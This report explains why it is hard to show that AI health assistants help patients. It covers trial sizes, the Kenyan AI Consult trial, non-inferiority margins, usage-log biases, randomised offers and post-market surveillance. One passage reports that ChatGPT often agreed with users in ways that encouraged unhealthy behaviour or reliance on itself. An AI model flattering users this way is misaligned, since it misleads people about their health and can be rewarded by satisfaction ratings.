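Even this number is too low, because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. The researchers allowed for this by planning for 1.5 times as many patients. With that adjustment, a trial would need about 26,000 patients per group, and the actual trial had only about a 22% chance of detecting a fall to 1.6%.

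Enrolling more patients with the same clinicians would not have solved the problem. The multiplier is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar the results of one clinician's patients are. The planned multiplier of 1.5 with 90 patients per clinician implies that ρ is about 0.0056. The multiplier grows with *m*, so each additional patient adds less information. With that value of ρ, a trial would need nearly 200 clinicians to detect the smaller benefit, however many patients each one saw, and Penda has little more than 100.

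Hospital admissions and deaths are more serious outcomes and depend less on judgment, but they are even rarer. In the trial, 14 patients with AI and 17 without were admitted or died, a rate of about 0.35%. By the same formula, detecting a fall of a fifth, to 0.28%, would take about 100,000 patients per group before allowing for differences between clinicians.

The researchers considered extending the trial to study these events. PATH, the charity that sponsored it, hired two outside academics to estimate how many patients it would need, and their simulations showed that it would take more than 100,000. Bilal Mateen, a senior author who works at PATH, told Michigan Public that the number was about 139,000. A trial with that many patients, divided into two groups, could detect a fall of roughly 24% if clustering were ignored. The calculation above gives a similar but larger number because it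 assumes a smaller benefit. The team decided that a trial of this size was not feasible.

Most trials of generative AI are far smaller. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 of them in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* and found a median of 100 participants. At a failure rate of 2%, a trial that size would have two failures on average. Small trials can measure whether people understood an explanation or liked a chatbot, but they have almost no chance of detecting rare harms or modest health benefits.

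### Better records and similar recoveries

Most of the treatment errors in the first study can't have mattered much to recovery within eight days, which helps explain how clinicians could make many fewer errors without a clear benefit to patients. The study's figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it, but only about 4% of the patients who answered the telephone were not feeling better.

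Suppose one treatment error in 50 leads to a treatment failure. The tool prevented about 72 errors per 1,000 visits, so it would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 visits. A trial would need about 150,000 patients per group to detect that, again before allowing for clinicians. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, similarly explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients need little treatment.

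Another possibility is that the tool improved the records more than the care. AI Consult let clinicians copy its suggestions into their notes, which the experts then judged. When the researchers checked specific decisions, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics or patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure were treated, they found no clear difference. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so care may still have changed, but the results make it unsafe to take the better-written plans as proof of better treatment.

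Clinicians also often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these visits and not at all in 23%. The trial is therefore a fair test of the tool as Penda uses it, with busy clinicians free to overrule the AI, but a poor guide to what would happen if everyone followed the advice.

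Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who were prescribed an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they received medicine. A company that counted return visits as failures could therefore reward needless prescriptions.

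### Showing that an AI is no worse

The Kenyan study was a superiority trial, designed to show that one group did better than the other. A claim that an AI outperforms doctors needs this kind of trial. For a cheaper or more convenient service, it may be enough to show that people do about as well as they would with a human professional.

To show that an AI service is at least about as good as doctors, researchers use a non-inferiority trial, because failing to find a difference is not enough. They decide in advance how much worse the service could be and still be acceptable, which is called the margin. The service passes if the confidence interval for the difference excludes any result worse than the margin.

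*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan, 2025) reports a trial that referred 368 American adults with prediabetes either to a fully automated programme, with an app and a digital scale, or to remote human coaches. After a year, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-coaching group had met targets based on weight, exercise and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The confidence interval ruled out the AI programme being more than 8.2 percentage points worse. The trial allowed a difference of up to 15 points, so the AI programme counted as non-inferior to human coaching.

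A reader who sees only the word "non-inferior" can't tell how generous that margin was. Human coaching succeeded for about 32% of people, and the margin allowed for an automated programme that succeeded for only 17%. A stricter margin would have required a larger trial. At these success rates, a trial with 80% power needs about 120 people per group for a 15-point margin but almost 1,100 for a five-point margin.

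*AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that people were also more likely to finish the automated programme than the human one (64% against 50%), but they did not get better results. Engagement is the easiest thing for a company to see, but it was again a poor substitute for the outcome.

The Kenyan trial had no margin, which is a reason for caution about reports that it found the tool safe. It is reassuring that the reviewers did not blame the AI for any of the deaths or hospital admissions. But the confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio of these events ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with a large reduction in the odds or with almost twice the odds. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as evidence that the two kinds of care are equally safe. Setting a margin now would not help, because anyone could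 choose one that the results already meet.

### Advice without a clinician

The prediabetes trial is one of the closest to a test of unsupervised AI advice that measures a health outcome. Other trials have tested narrow programmes for people who already had a diagnosis. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* lists a 2023 trial in which a conversational AI adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* describes a trial of a coaching app for people with uncontrolled high blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes Alive-PD, an older automated programme that set weekly diet and exercise goals.

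| What the AI did | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted insulin doses | Clinicians adjusting the doses | Blood sugar under control in 81.3% against 25.0% |
| Coached people with high blood pressure | A tracking app and a home monitor | Blood pressure 2.0 mmHg lower after six months, which could be chance |
| Coached people with prediabetes (Alive-PD) | Usual care without digital coaching | HbA1c fell by 0.26 percentage points against 0.18 |

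The insulin result is striking, but the trial had only 32 participants, and the difference was 13 people out of 16 against four out of 16. It is still good evidence that frequent automated adjustments can work better than occasional attention from a clinician for this task. People using the blood pressure app became more confident about controlling their blood pressure, but it did not clearly fall. *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management* reviews nine studies and finds similarly mixed effects on blood pressure, although chatbots often improved people's knowledge or how well they kept to treatment.

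These trials were feasible because everyone had the same condition and researchers could measure it within months. Someone who opens a general health assistant may have a rash, a sick child or a worrying test result, and no single measurement covers them all. In other trials, a chatbot talks to patients before they see a doctor. *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* discusses one of these. No trial appears to have assigned people with new symptoms to either a general assistant or a doctor and counted how many got better.

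### Google's trial inside a consumer app

Google has shown that a company can run a randomised study inside a health app that people already use. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Google randomly assigned 5,960 consenting American adults to a plain chatbot or to one of two versions of an assistant that helped them prepare for an appointment. The assistant asked about their situation, explained what to expect and drew up a list of questions for the doctor. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions.

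The main outcome was how prepared people felt straight after the conversation. Among those who used the assistant, 73.8% felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain chatbot. More of the assistant's users were also confident that they knew what to ask (81.4% against 67.1%). Three doctors who reviewed 272 completed conversations rated 67.2% of the assistant's as comprehensive throughout, compared with 50.6% of the plain chatbot's. They found no significant difference in safety.

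These results are good evidence that instructions can make the same model more useful to people, but much weaker evidence of any effect on health. Two weeks later, only 59 of the 95 people who answered a follow-up survey had seen a clinician. Among those 59, 71.7% of the assistant's users and 69.2% of the others had raised the topics they had prepared. The study did not record whether anyone's treatment or health changed.

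Most participants also dropped out of the comparison after random assignment. Only 802 of the 5,960 had a relevant conversation that Google could analyse, and the two groups were no longer closely matched. Specialist appointments accounted for 35% of conversations with the assistant and 23% of those with the plain chatbot. The people who remained in each group may also have differed in ways nobody measured.

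Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the doctors' ratings of the same conversations. A company therefore can't treat users' satisfaction as evidence of good medical advice, or assume that advice doctors approve of will leave people feeling better prepared.

### Models that change before the results arrive

The Kenyan trial tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025. It enrolled its last patient in July, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. By the time *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026, GPT-5.5 was also out. Enrolment took less than three months, and most of the delay came afterwards. At the same pace, enrolling the 52,000 patients needed to detect the smaller benefit would have taken about 15 months.

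*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) argues that conventional trials suit AI badly for this reason, and recommends drawing on adaptive platform trials, which keep running while researchers add new versions and drop old ones. The review mainly concerns systems that predict risks, but the design could also work for chatbots. It saves the time needed to set up each new trial, but comparing any two versions still takes just as many patients. Comparing two good models would probably take more patients than comparing either with no AI, because the difference between them is probably smaller.

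A company could instead run one large trial and then check each new model with quicker tests. This is reasonable if the quicker tests predict what happens to patients. In Kenya, records scored better but patient outcomes did not measurably improve, so a new model's better scores would be weak evidence that its patients would do better. Newer models can also be worse at some tasks, as GPT-5.5 was on Microsoft's complex cases when given only a simple prompt.

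An old trial can still be informative if the model's quality was not the main obstacle to better outcomes. A better model would not improve outcomes for patients who would have recovered anyway, or make clinicians act on alerts they ignore. Penda also chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly enough to be useful during a visit, and a slower model with better reasoning might have had less effect. But a null result from 2025 can't show that the assistants available in December 2026 make no difference.

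Readers at least need to know which model a trial tested. Ko and colleagues found that only 17 of 74 reports gave full details of the version, including whether it had changed during the trial. If a company updates its model halfway through, the result is an average over two products, and both may be out of use by the time the trial is published.

### When the alternative is no care

For people who can't see a doctor, researchers should compare an assistant with whatever those people would otherwise use, as Bean and colleagues did. Many people are in this position in sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

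The choice of comparator can reverse a trial's conclusion. Suppose 70 of every 100 people make the right decision after seeing a doctor, 60 after using an assistant and 50 with neither. Separate trials would correctly show that the assistant is worse than a doctor and better than no care.

Whether the product helps overall then depends on who uses it. If 30 of 100 users would otherwise have seen a doctor and now don't, those 30 make three fewer right decisions in total and the other 70 make seven more. If the number is 60, they make six fewer and the other 40 make four more, so the product does net harm even though the quality of its advice is the same.

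Researchers can't ethically forbid people to see a doctor, so they can't run the simplest trial comparing an AI assistant with no care. They could instead offer the assistant to a random half of the people on a waiting list, or half of an app's users, and leave everyone free to seek other care. The result would reflect the effects both on people the assistant helped and on those who didn't see a doctor because of it.

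## Can benefit be shown from the records of millions of users?

A trial that could detect a modest fall in hospital admissions or deaths would need more than 100,000 patients. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, far more than any trial could recruit, but OpenAI rarely knows what happened to them afterwards.

### What a company sees

A company that runs a health assistant has the questions, the answers and the time of each message. It can see whether a user rated an answer, came back the next day or stopped using the product. It usually doesn't learn the final diagnosis, what care the person received or whether they died. Someone who asks about chest pain and never returns may have recovered, gone to hospital, switched to another chatbot or died, and the log looks the same in each case.

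Connected medical records fill part of this gap, since a later diagnosis could show up there. But OpenAI warns that these records may be incomplete or out of date. For example, a record can still list a drug that the patient has stopped taking. If a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. It has promised not to use connected records to train its foundation models or target advertising, and its launch announcement describes no plan to use the records to study users' health.

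Companies that also provide care can see more of what happens to their users. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) compares five companies' products. Amazon connects its assistant to its own pharmacy and to One Medical, which has more than 200 clinics. When the assistant advises someone to see a doctor, Amazon could therefore check whether they went to One Medical and, if so, what the doctor found. At Verily, which belongs to Google's parent company, licensed clinicians review users' records.

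### What the usage studies measured

Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's general chatbot from January 2026. Software removed names and other identifying details, and a language model summarised each conversation. The analysis used only these summaries. This protects users' privacy but makes it very hard to connect a conversation to a hospital record.

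About 40% of the conversations asked for general health information, and nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions. Questions about symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on outcomes, so they could not tell whether anyone sought care or made a better decision. They recommend that future research link conversations to outcomes.

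They also found that one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or an ageing parent. A company that compared such a conversation with the user's own medical record would be checking the wrong patient's record.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) also reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. Americans who live more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital send it about 580,000 healthcare messages a week. Seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which OpenAI defines as 8am to 5pm. If people asked at an even rate around the clock, 62.5% would fall outside those hours, so the reported share is weaker evidence of unmet need than it may seem.

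OpenAI uses individual stories to illustrate the effect on patients. In one, a woman in Indonesia suddenly lost vision in one eye, and her daughter in San Francisco described the symptoms to ChatGPT, which warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother went to hospital and later recovered 95% of the vision in that eye. ChatGPT may well have helped her, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could find stories like this even if its product did more harm than good.

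Researchers outside the companies can study usage if people share their chat histories. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 health conversations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies for how likely and how severe any harm would be, and for whether they included adequate safeguards. By these ratings, about one in five conversations contained a high-risk reply.

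The researchers then gave the AI judge a profile of what each user had revealed in earlier conversations. With this profile, the judge rated about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe as high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most. For example, fasting is harmless for most healthy adults, but not for someone who mentioned an ulcer a month earlier. Real histories are valuable for finding this kind of danger because tests with isolated questions miss it.

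A risk score is only a judgement about the advice. Nobody knows how many users followed the advice or what happened to those who did. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, but this review did not cover dangerous replies that the AI judge had missed.

None of these three studies linked conversations to later outcomes. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did so at a public hospital in China that offered a chatbot to some of its patients and kept medical records on all of them.

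### Why plain comparisons mislead

A company that knows its users' outcomes still needs something to compare them with, and people who use an assistant differ from those who don't. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning*, surveyed people with chronic illnesses who had registered for Ash, a mental health chatbot. Two of the four researchers work for its maker, and a third received a stipend from it. Among active users, 61% said their mental health had improved over six months, compared with 34% of non-users. Active users also missed work less often. The researchers valued that difference at about $1 million a year for an employer with 1,000 staff.

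People who keep using a health app may already be more motivated or less ill than those who stop. Van Swearingen and colleagues mention this "healthy adherer" effect, which also appears in drug trials, where patients who reliably take a placebo tend to do better than those who don't. Their choice of groups could add to the bias. Active users had at least six sessions and non-users had at most one, so anyone who quit after three sessions because Ash wasn't helping was in neither group. Of the people the company invited to take the survey, only 4.5% of active users and 0.7% of non-users completed it.

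The researchers adjusted their results for high blood pressure, the only illness that was clearly more common in one group. They could not adjust for motivation because they had not measured it, and they acknowledge that the study cannot establish cause. Surveying a million users in the same way would reduce the margin of error but not the bias from motivation.

People also tend to ask about their health when something is already wrong. Suppose that 2% of people who ask an assistant about chest pain are admitted to hospital within a month, compared with 0.1% of its other users. The assistant would seem to multiply the risk by 20, although the illness causing the pain explains the difference. Comparing how people feel when they ask with how they feel two weeks later creates the opposite bias, because most sore throats clear up in that time anyway and the assistant would get the credit.

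Users who are harmed may also stop responding. Suppose that bad advice harms 300 of 10,000 users, and the company surveys all 10,000. If 40% of the unharmed users reply but only 10% of the harmed ones do, because the rest are too ill, have deleted the app or have died, the company gets 3,910 replies, of which 30 report harm. The company would then estimate the rate of harm at 0.8%, when the true rate is 3%.

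The doctors in Google's study of appointment preparation could have missed dissatisfied users for a similar reason. Participants abandoned 42% of the conversations, and the doctors rated only completed ones. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* acknowledges that the ratings would be too favourable if people left because the assistant served them badly. Return visits are also hard to interpret, because someone who comes back every day may find the assistant useful or may still be ill.

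Users can even be more satisfied when the advice is wrong. A man with chest pain who hopes it is only heartburn may give a good rating to an assistant that agrees with him and be annoyed by one that tells him to call an ambulance. In a quarter of the 128 high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, ChatGPT encouraged unhealthy behaviour or reliance on itself, mostly by agreeing with the user. A company that chose between models by their ratings could end up favouring the one that does this more.

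### Staggered releases and model updates

These biases arise largely because people choose whether to use an assistant and whether to report back. A company decides who gets a new product and when, so it can make fairer comparisons.

Microsoft first admitted people to Copilot Health from a waiting list, and OpenAI gave its health features to a small group six months before it opened them to other Americans. Neither company said in its announcements that it had chosen the early users at random. If early users are the keenest or the sickest, comparing them with people who joined later has the same problem as the Ash study.

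Suppose instead that a company has 400,000 people on a waiting list and admits a random 100,000 each month. In the first month, it can compare the 100,000 who have the assistant with the 300,000 still waiting, and in the second month it can compare 200,000 with 200,000. Both groups live through the same month, so a bad flu season affects them equally. After three months nobody is left on the list, so this design can't show effects that take a year to appear. People on the list can also ask a general chatbot, so the comparison would show what the new product adds to the chatbots people already have.

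If a company released the product region by region, it could look for an effect in published hospital statistics, without access to anyone's records. But any effect would be hard to see. If 5% of a region's people use the assistant and it prevents one in ten of their emergency visits, the region's total falls by only 0.5%, assuming users are about as likely as others to need emergency care. Ordinary variation from one winter to the next could easily hide a drop that small.

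A model update changes the advice many people get on the same day, whether or not they want the change. A company could compare people who asked about symptoms in the month before the update with those who asked in the month after. But a heatwave, a news story or a redesigned app could change who asks and how ill they are.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella ran into this problem when they compared models. The share of high-risk conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, including among people who had used successive models. GPT-5.2 did better in India and Nigeria, though the data included few conversations with it. The newer models may have given riskier advice, for instance because they refused fewer questions. People may also have brought ChatGPT more serious problems as they came to trust it. The researchers could not fully separate the effect of the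 model from that of the period in which people used it.

Comparing models that are available at the same time doesn't necessarily help. When OpenAI released its health features in July, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users could choose the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the two would partly mean comparing people who pay with people who don't.

A company could avoid both problems by withholding an update from a random tenth of its users for a month. This would show whether the new model serves people better than the old one, but not whether either is better than having no assistant.

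### Following a random sample

All these designs still require outcome data. A company could draw a random sample of people who have asked about symptoms and request permission to follow them up. A few weeks later, an independent research group could look for them in hospital records and death registers. The group could do this without showing the company any medical records or the hospitals any conversations.

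Suppose researchers follow 10,000 people whom an assistant advised to stay at home, and find that 20 were in hospital within three days with an illness the assistant should have taken seriously. The rate is 0.2% (95% confidence interval about 0.12% to 0.31%). This would be a useful measure of how often the assistant's advice to stay at home is wrong, which thumbs-down ratings could not provide. Without a comparison group, though, it wouldn't show whether the same people would have done better by searching the web or telephoning a nurse.

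People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited participants in about three months by paying them to share their complete chat histories, but these people already did small paid tasks online, and those in India and Pakistan were mostly young men. Researchers can compare volunteers with people who refused, using what the company already knows, such as their age and what they asked, but they can't check for differences that nobody recorded.

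Records also can't show how much an assistant contributed to a decision. The 25 patients whom Cao and colleagues followed used chatbots to negotiate decisions with their clinicians. If a patient uses a chatbot's suggestion to persuade a doctor to order a scan, and the scan finds a tumour, the hospital will record the scan and the tumour but probably not the chatbot. Researchers need a comparison group to find out how often doctors would have ordered such scans anyway.

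### Offering the assistant at random

A company can also invite a random half of a large group to use the assistant, leave everyone free to seek other help, and compare the invited half with the rest. People who ignore the invitation stay in the invited half, because removing them would bring back the difference between users and non-users.

This comparison gives the effect of the offer. To estimate the effect of using the assistant, researchers divide by the difference in use:

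effect of use = (rate of bad outcomes with the offer − rate without it) ÷ (share who use the assistant with the offer − share who use it without)

All the figures in this example are invented. A bad outcome could be an emergency admission or a death within six months.

| | Offered the assistant | Not offered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 100,000 | |
| Used the assistant | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
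| Had a bad outcome | 1.94% | 2.00% | −0.06 points |

Dividing −0.06 by 0.30 gives −0.2, so using the assistant cut the risk of a bad outcome by an estimated 0.2 percentage points. Counting people gives the same result. The offer led 30,000 more people to use the assistant, and the invited group had 60 fewer bad outcomes, which is 0.2% of 30,000.

But 60 fewer bad outcomes could easily be luck. The standard error, which measures how much a difference typically varies by chance, is about 0.062 percentage points, slightly more than the observed difference of 0.06. Among people who used the assistant because of the offer, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.6 points in the rate of bad outcomes to a rise of 0.2. By the usual formula for trial size, a trial would need about 840,000 people per group, or 1.7 million in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this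 small.

The number is so large mainly because the invitation did not change most people's behaviour. If everyone in the invited group used the assistant and nobody else did, the same benefit to each user would produce a difference of 0.2 points between the groups, and about 146,000 people would be enough. If 25% of the uninvited people found the assistant on their own, the rates of use in the two groups would differ by only 15 points, and the trial would need about 6.8 million people. A product that is already popular is therefore harder to test this way.

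Even 1.7 million is less than 1% of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each week. Finding that many people is much easier than learning the outcomes of all 1.7 million, including the 60% of invited people who never open the assistant. A hospital, a health insurer or a national health service would be better able to collect those outcomes than a technology company.

The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

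- Chance alone decides who gets the offer.
- The offer affects health only by getting people to use the assistant. An invitation that also reminded people to book a check-up would break this assumption.
- Nobody avoids the assistant because of the offer.
- One person's offer does not affect another's health. Users who pass the advice on to uninvited relatives would make the assistant look less effective than it is.

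Even if all of this holds, the estimate applies only to the 30% of people who used the assistant because of the offer. The 10% who would have used it anyway may benefit more than this group, or less. A clear benefit would support the claim that the assistant outperforms doctors only if people would have seen a doctor instead.

### The experiment in Sichuan

Chen and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. Patients who booked an appointment online were randomly assigned either to receive a link to a chatbot that could discuss their symptoms before the visit or to receive no link. The researchers matched the chat logs to the hospital's records, so they could see the prescriptions and tests for all 11,666 visits in the main comparison, whether or not the patient had used the chatbot.

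Patients used it before 17.1% of the visits for which they had a link. Users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital than non-users, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading.

The chatbot usually attached a warning when it mentioned a drug, but it recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The offer shifted doctors' decisions in the same direction, reducing the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raising the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points. Dividing 4.6 by 0.171 gives a fall in prescribing of about 27 points for patients who used the chatbot because of the offer.

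Doctors might have changed how they treated everyone after meeting patients who had used the chatbot. To test for this, the researchers had also randomly assigned 62 of the 179 doctors to see no patients with access to it. Uninvited patients received similar care from both groups of doctors, so there was no sign that the effect had spread. The two groups' prescribing and testing also became similar again once the experiment ended, which makes it more likely that the chatbot caused the earlier difference.

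The 27-point figure is less certain than the 4.6-point figure because it depends on the offer having had no effect on patients who never opened the chatbot. The hospital also sent invited patients a message encouraging them to use it, and conversations averaged only 1.2 questions. If the message alone had lowered prescribing by one point among patients who ignored the link, the 27-point estimate for users would be almost five points too high.

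It is also unclear whether fewer prescriptions made anyone healthier. Chinese hospitals often overprescribe antibiotics, so some patients probably avoided drugs they did not need, but others may have missed useful treatment. Invited patients were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of better health, since people may return less often for other reasons.

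Among patients who answered a survey, those who had been invited were less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice than uninvited patients who saw the same doctors. The survey is weak evidence because only 11% of invited patients and 13.5% of uninvited patients replied. If the difference is real, patients may have been unhappy about not getting a drug they didn't need, which would make satisfaction as poor a guide here as it is in a chatbot's ratings.

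One hospital could detect the change in prescribing within a month because most visits end with a prescription. Emergency admissions and deaths are much rarer, and patients may go to a different hospital when they get worse. Measuring those outcomes would take many more patients and records from every hospital they might use.

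## How would rare harms be noticed after release?

A harm that affects one user in several thousand is too rare for most trials to detect, but a popular health assistant could still cause it tens of thousands of times. For drugs and medical devices, regulators collect reports of individual cases, search them for patterns and check the patterns against health records. A case gets reported only if somebody suspects that the product played a part, and people are less likely to suspect a chatbot's advice than a pill.

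### From a report to a recall

Surveillance usually starts when a doctor, patient or manufacturer suspects that a product has done harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long published reports on medical devices in a database called MAUDE. According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, while doctors, patients and consumers can report voluntarily. A manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again.

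The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) describes a *BMJ* study in which nearly 30% of the reports from September 2019 to December 2022 were late or lacked valid dates. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, and planned to add device reports by the end of May.

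A signal is a pattern suggesting that a product may cause a particular harm. Every quarter, the FDA posts potential signals from the reports it receives. It can then look for the same harm in the records of people who used the product, including cases nobody reported. This is called active surveillance.

The FDA's main system for this, Sentinel, runs standard analyses on insurance claims from several sources. In April 2024 it covered 128.7 million people whose records were still growing, according to Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). In one case, the FDA found a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. The agency used Sentinel to see how many children took beta-blockers and how often this happened to them, then approved a label warning.

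Sentinel can also search for harms that nobody has reported. Two of these searches have produced statistically significant alerts, but the FDA decided that neither needed further evaluation. Active surveillance is less developed for devices. FDA officials told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that health records and insurance claims often don't identify the device a patient used, and that funding was also a problem.

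If a danger seems real, a company can change the label, warn doctors or recall the product. The FDA can also request or order a recall. A recall may mean correcting the product instead of removing it.

### A drug that looked safe in its trials

Bayer sold cerivastatin, one of the cholesterol drugs called statins, as Baycol. Researchers tested it for the known side effects of statins in trials and found it no riskier than the others. American doctors wrote nearly ten million prescriptions for it between 1998 and 2001, according to Harder's *Dangerous Practices*. During those years it became clear that Baycol caused rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can be fatal, more often than other statins.

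Bayer withdrew the drug in August 2001. Mac Carthy (2001) told doctors in *Market withdrawal of Baycol (cerivastatin)* that the company had received reports of the muscle damage at a higher rate than for other statins, especially in patients who also took gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats. Bayer had already warned against combining the two, but doctors kept prescribing them together. CBS News' *Deaths Spur Cholesterol Drug Recall* reported that about 700,000 Americans had taken Baycol and that 31 U.S. deaths were linked to the muscle damage. According to *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments*, Baycol's reported death rates were 16 to 86 times as high as those for other statins.

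FDA researchers later checked the records of more than 250,000 people who took statins. Harder reports that Baycol caused just over five cases of the condition for every 10,000 people treated for a year, about 12 times the rate for other statins. Among people who took Baycol with gemfibrozil, more than one in ten developed it each year.

A trial of 2,000 people taking Baycol alone for a year would have had about one case on average, with a roughly 37% chance of none. Competent researchers could therefore have missed the danger.

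People still disagree about whether Bayer acted soon enough. Paid expert witnesses against the company wrote that its own analysis of doctors' reports had suggested a tenfold risk by December 1999. A lawyer for Bayer replied that the company had sent the FDA everything required, and that the best analysis at the time showed a danger only for people taking both drugs.

Baycol was a fairly easy case for surveillance because rhabdomyolysis is rare, doctors already associated it with statins, and prescriptions showed who had taken the drug.

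### How much "no known cases" can prove

Suppose that researchers follow *n* users of a health assistant and find no case of some serious harm. If each user's risk is *p*, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound is the risk at which this probability falls to 5%, which happens when *np* is almost exactly 3. This gives the rule of three:

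upper bound on the risk ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If none of 10,000 users comes to harm, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Among the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week, a risk of that size would mean about 90,000 people harmed. To lower that upper limit to 1 in 100,000, researchers would have to follow 300,000 users without finding a case.

The rule assumes that the researchers would have found every case. If a company waits for complaints and only one harmed user in 20 complains, hearing nothing from 10,000 users is no better than checking 500 and finding no harm. The upper bound is then 3 in 500, or about 1 in 167. Nobody knows what share of harmed chatbot users complain, so a company that says it has had no reports of serious harm has given no usable upper bound.

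### Comparing reports on different products

Reports can point to a danger even if nobody knows how many people use a product. One common tool is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = (share of the product's reports that describe the harm) ÷ (share of other products' reports that describe it)

In an invented example, a database has 200 reports on one chatbot and 5,000 on other products. Delayed treatment is described in 30 of the chatbot reports (15%) and 150 of the others (3%), so the ratio of the two shares is 5.

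A ratio of 5 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean that the chatbot's users are five times as likely to get treatment late. News of a lawsuit might have prompted more of them to report delays. Unrelated complaints can also hide a problem. If another 200 people reported trouble logging in, the share of reports about late treatment would drop to 7.5% and the ratio to 2.5, even though just as many people had been treated late. A product that caused every kind of harm five times as often as its competitors would have a ratio of about 1.

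The number of reported harms alone can't show how many a product caused. According to GAO, the FDA had received over 500 reports of deaths associated with a breathing machine for sleep apnoea before it left the market in 2024. Some of those people would have died anyway. The FDA also warns that device reports cannot establish how often a problem occurs or which of two devices is safer.

### The record on AI devices

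By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 of them to 943 reports in the FDA's MAUDE database from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood-sugar monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. These two may be no more dangerous than the rest, because their makers may report more diligently and nobody knows how often people used each device. Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but in their breakdown the four most-reported types account for only 82%.

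None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't state whether a health professional had sent them. Two reports were classified as deaths, although there was no sign in either case that the device was responsible. The categories also fit AI badly, because an AI that does worse with patients unlike those in its training data may be dangerous without having malfunctioned in the usual sense. Even finding the reports is laborious because the naming systems have no codes for AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*.

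Recalls are somewhat more informative. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of them. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route.

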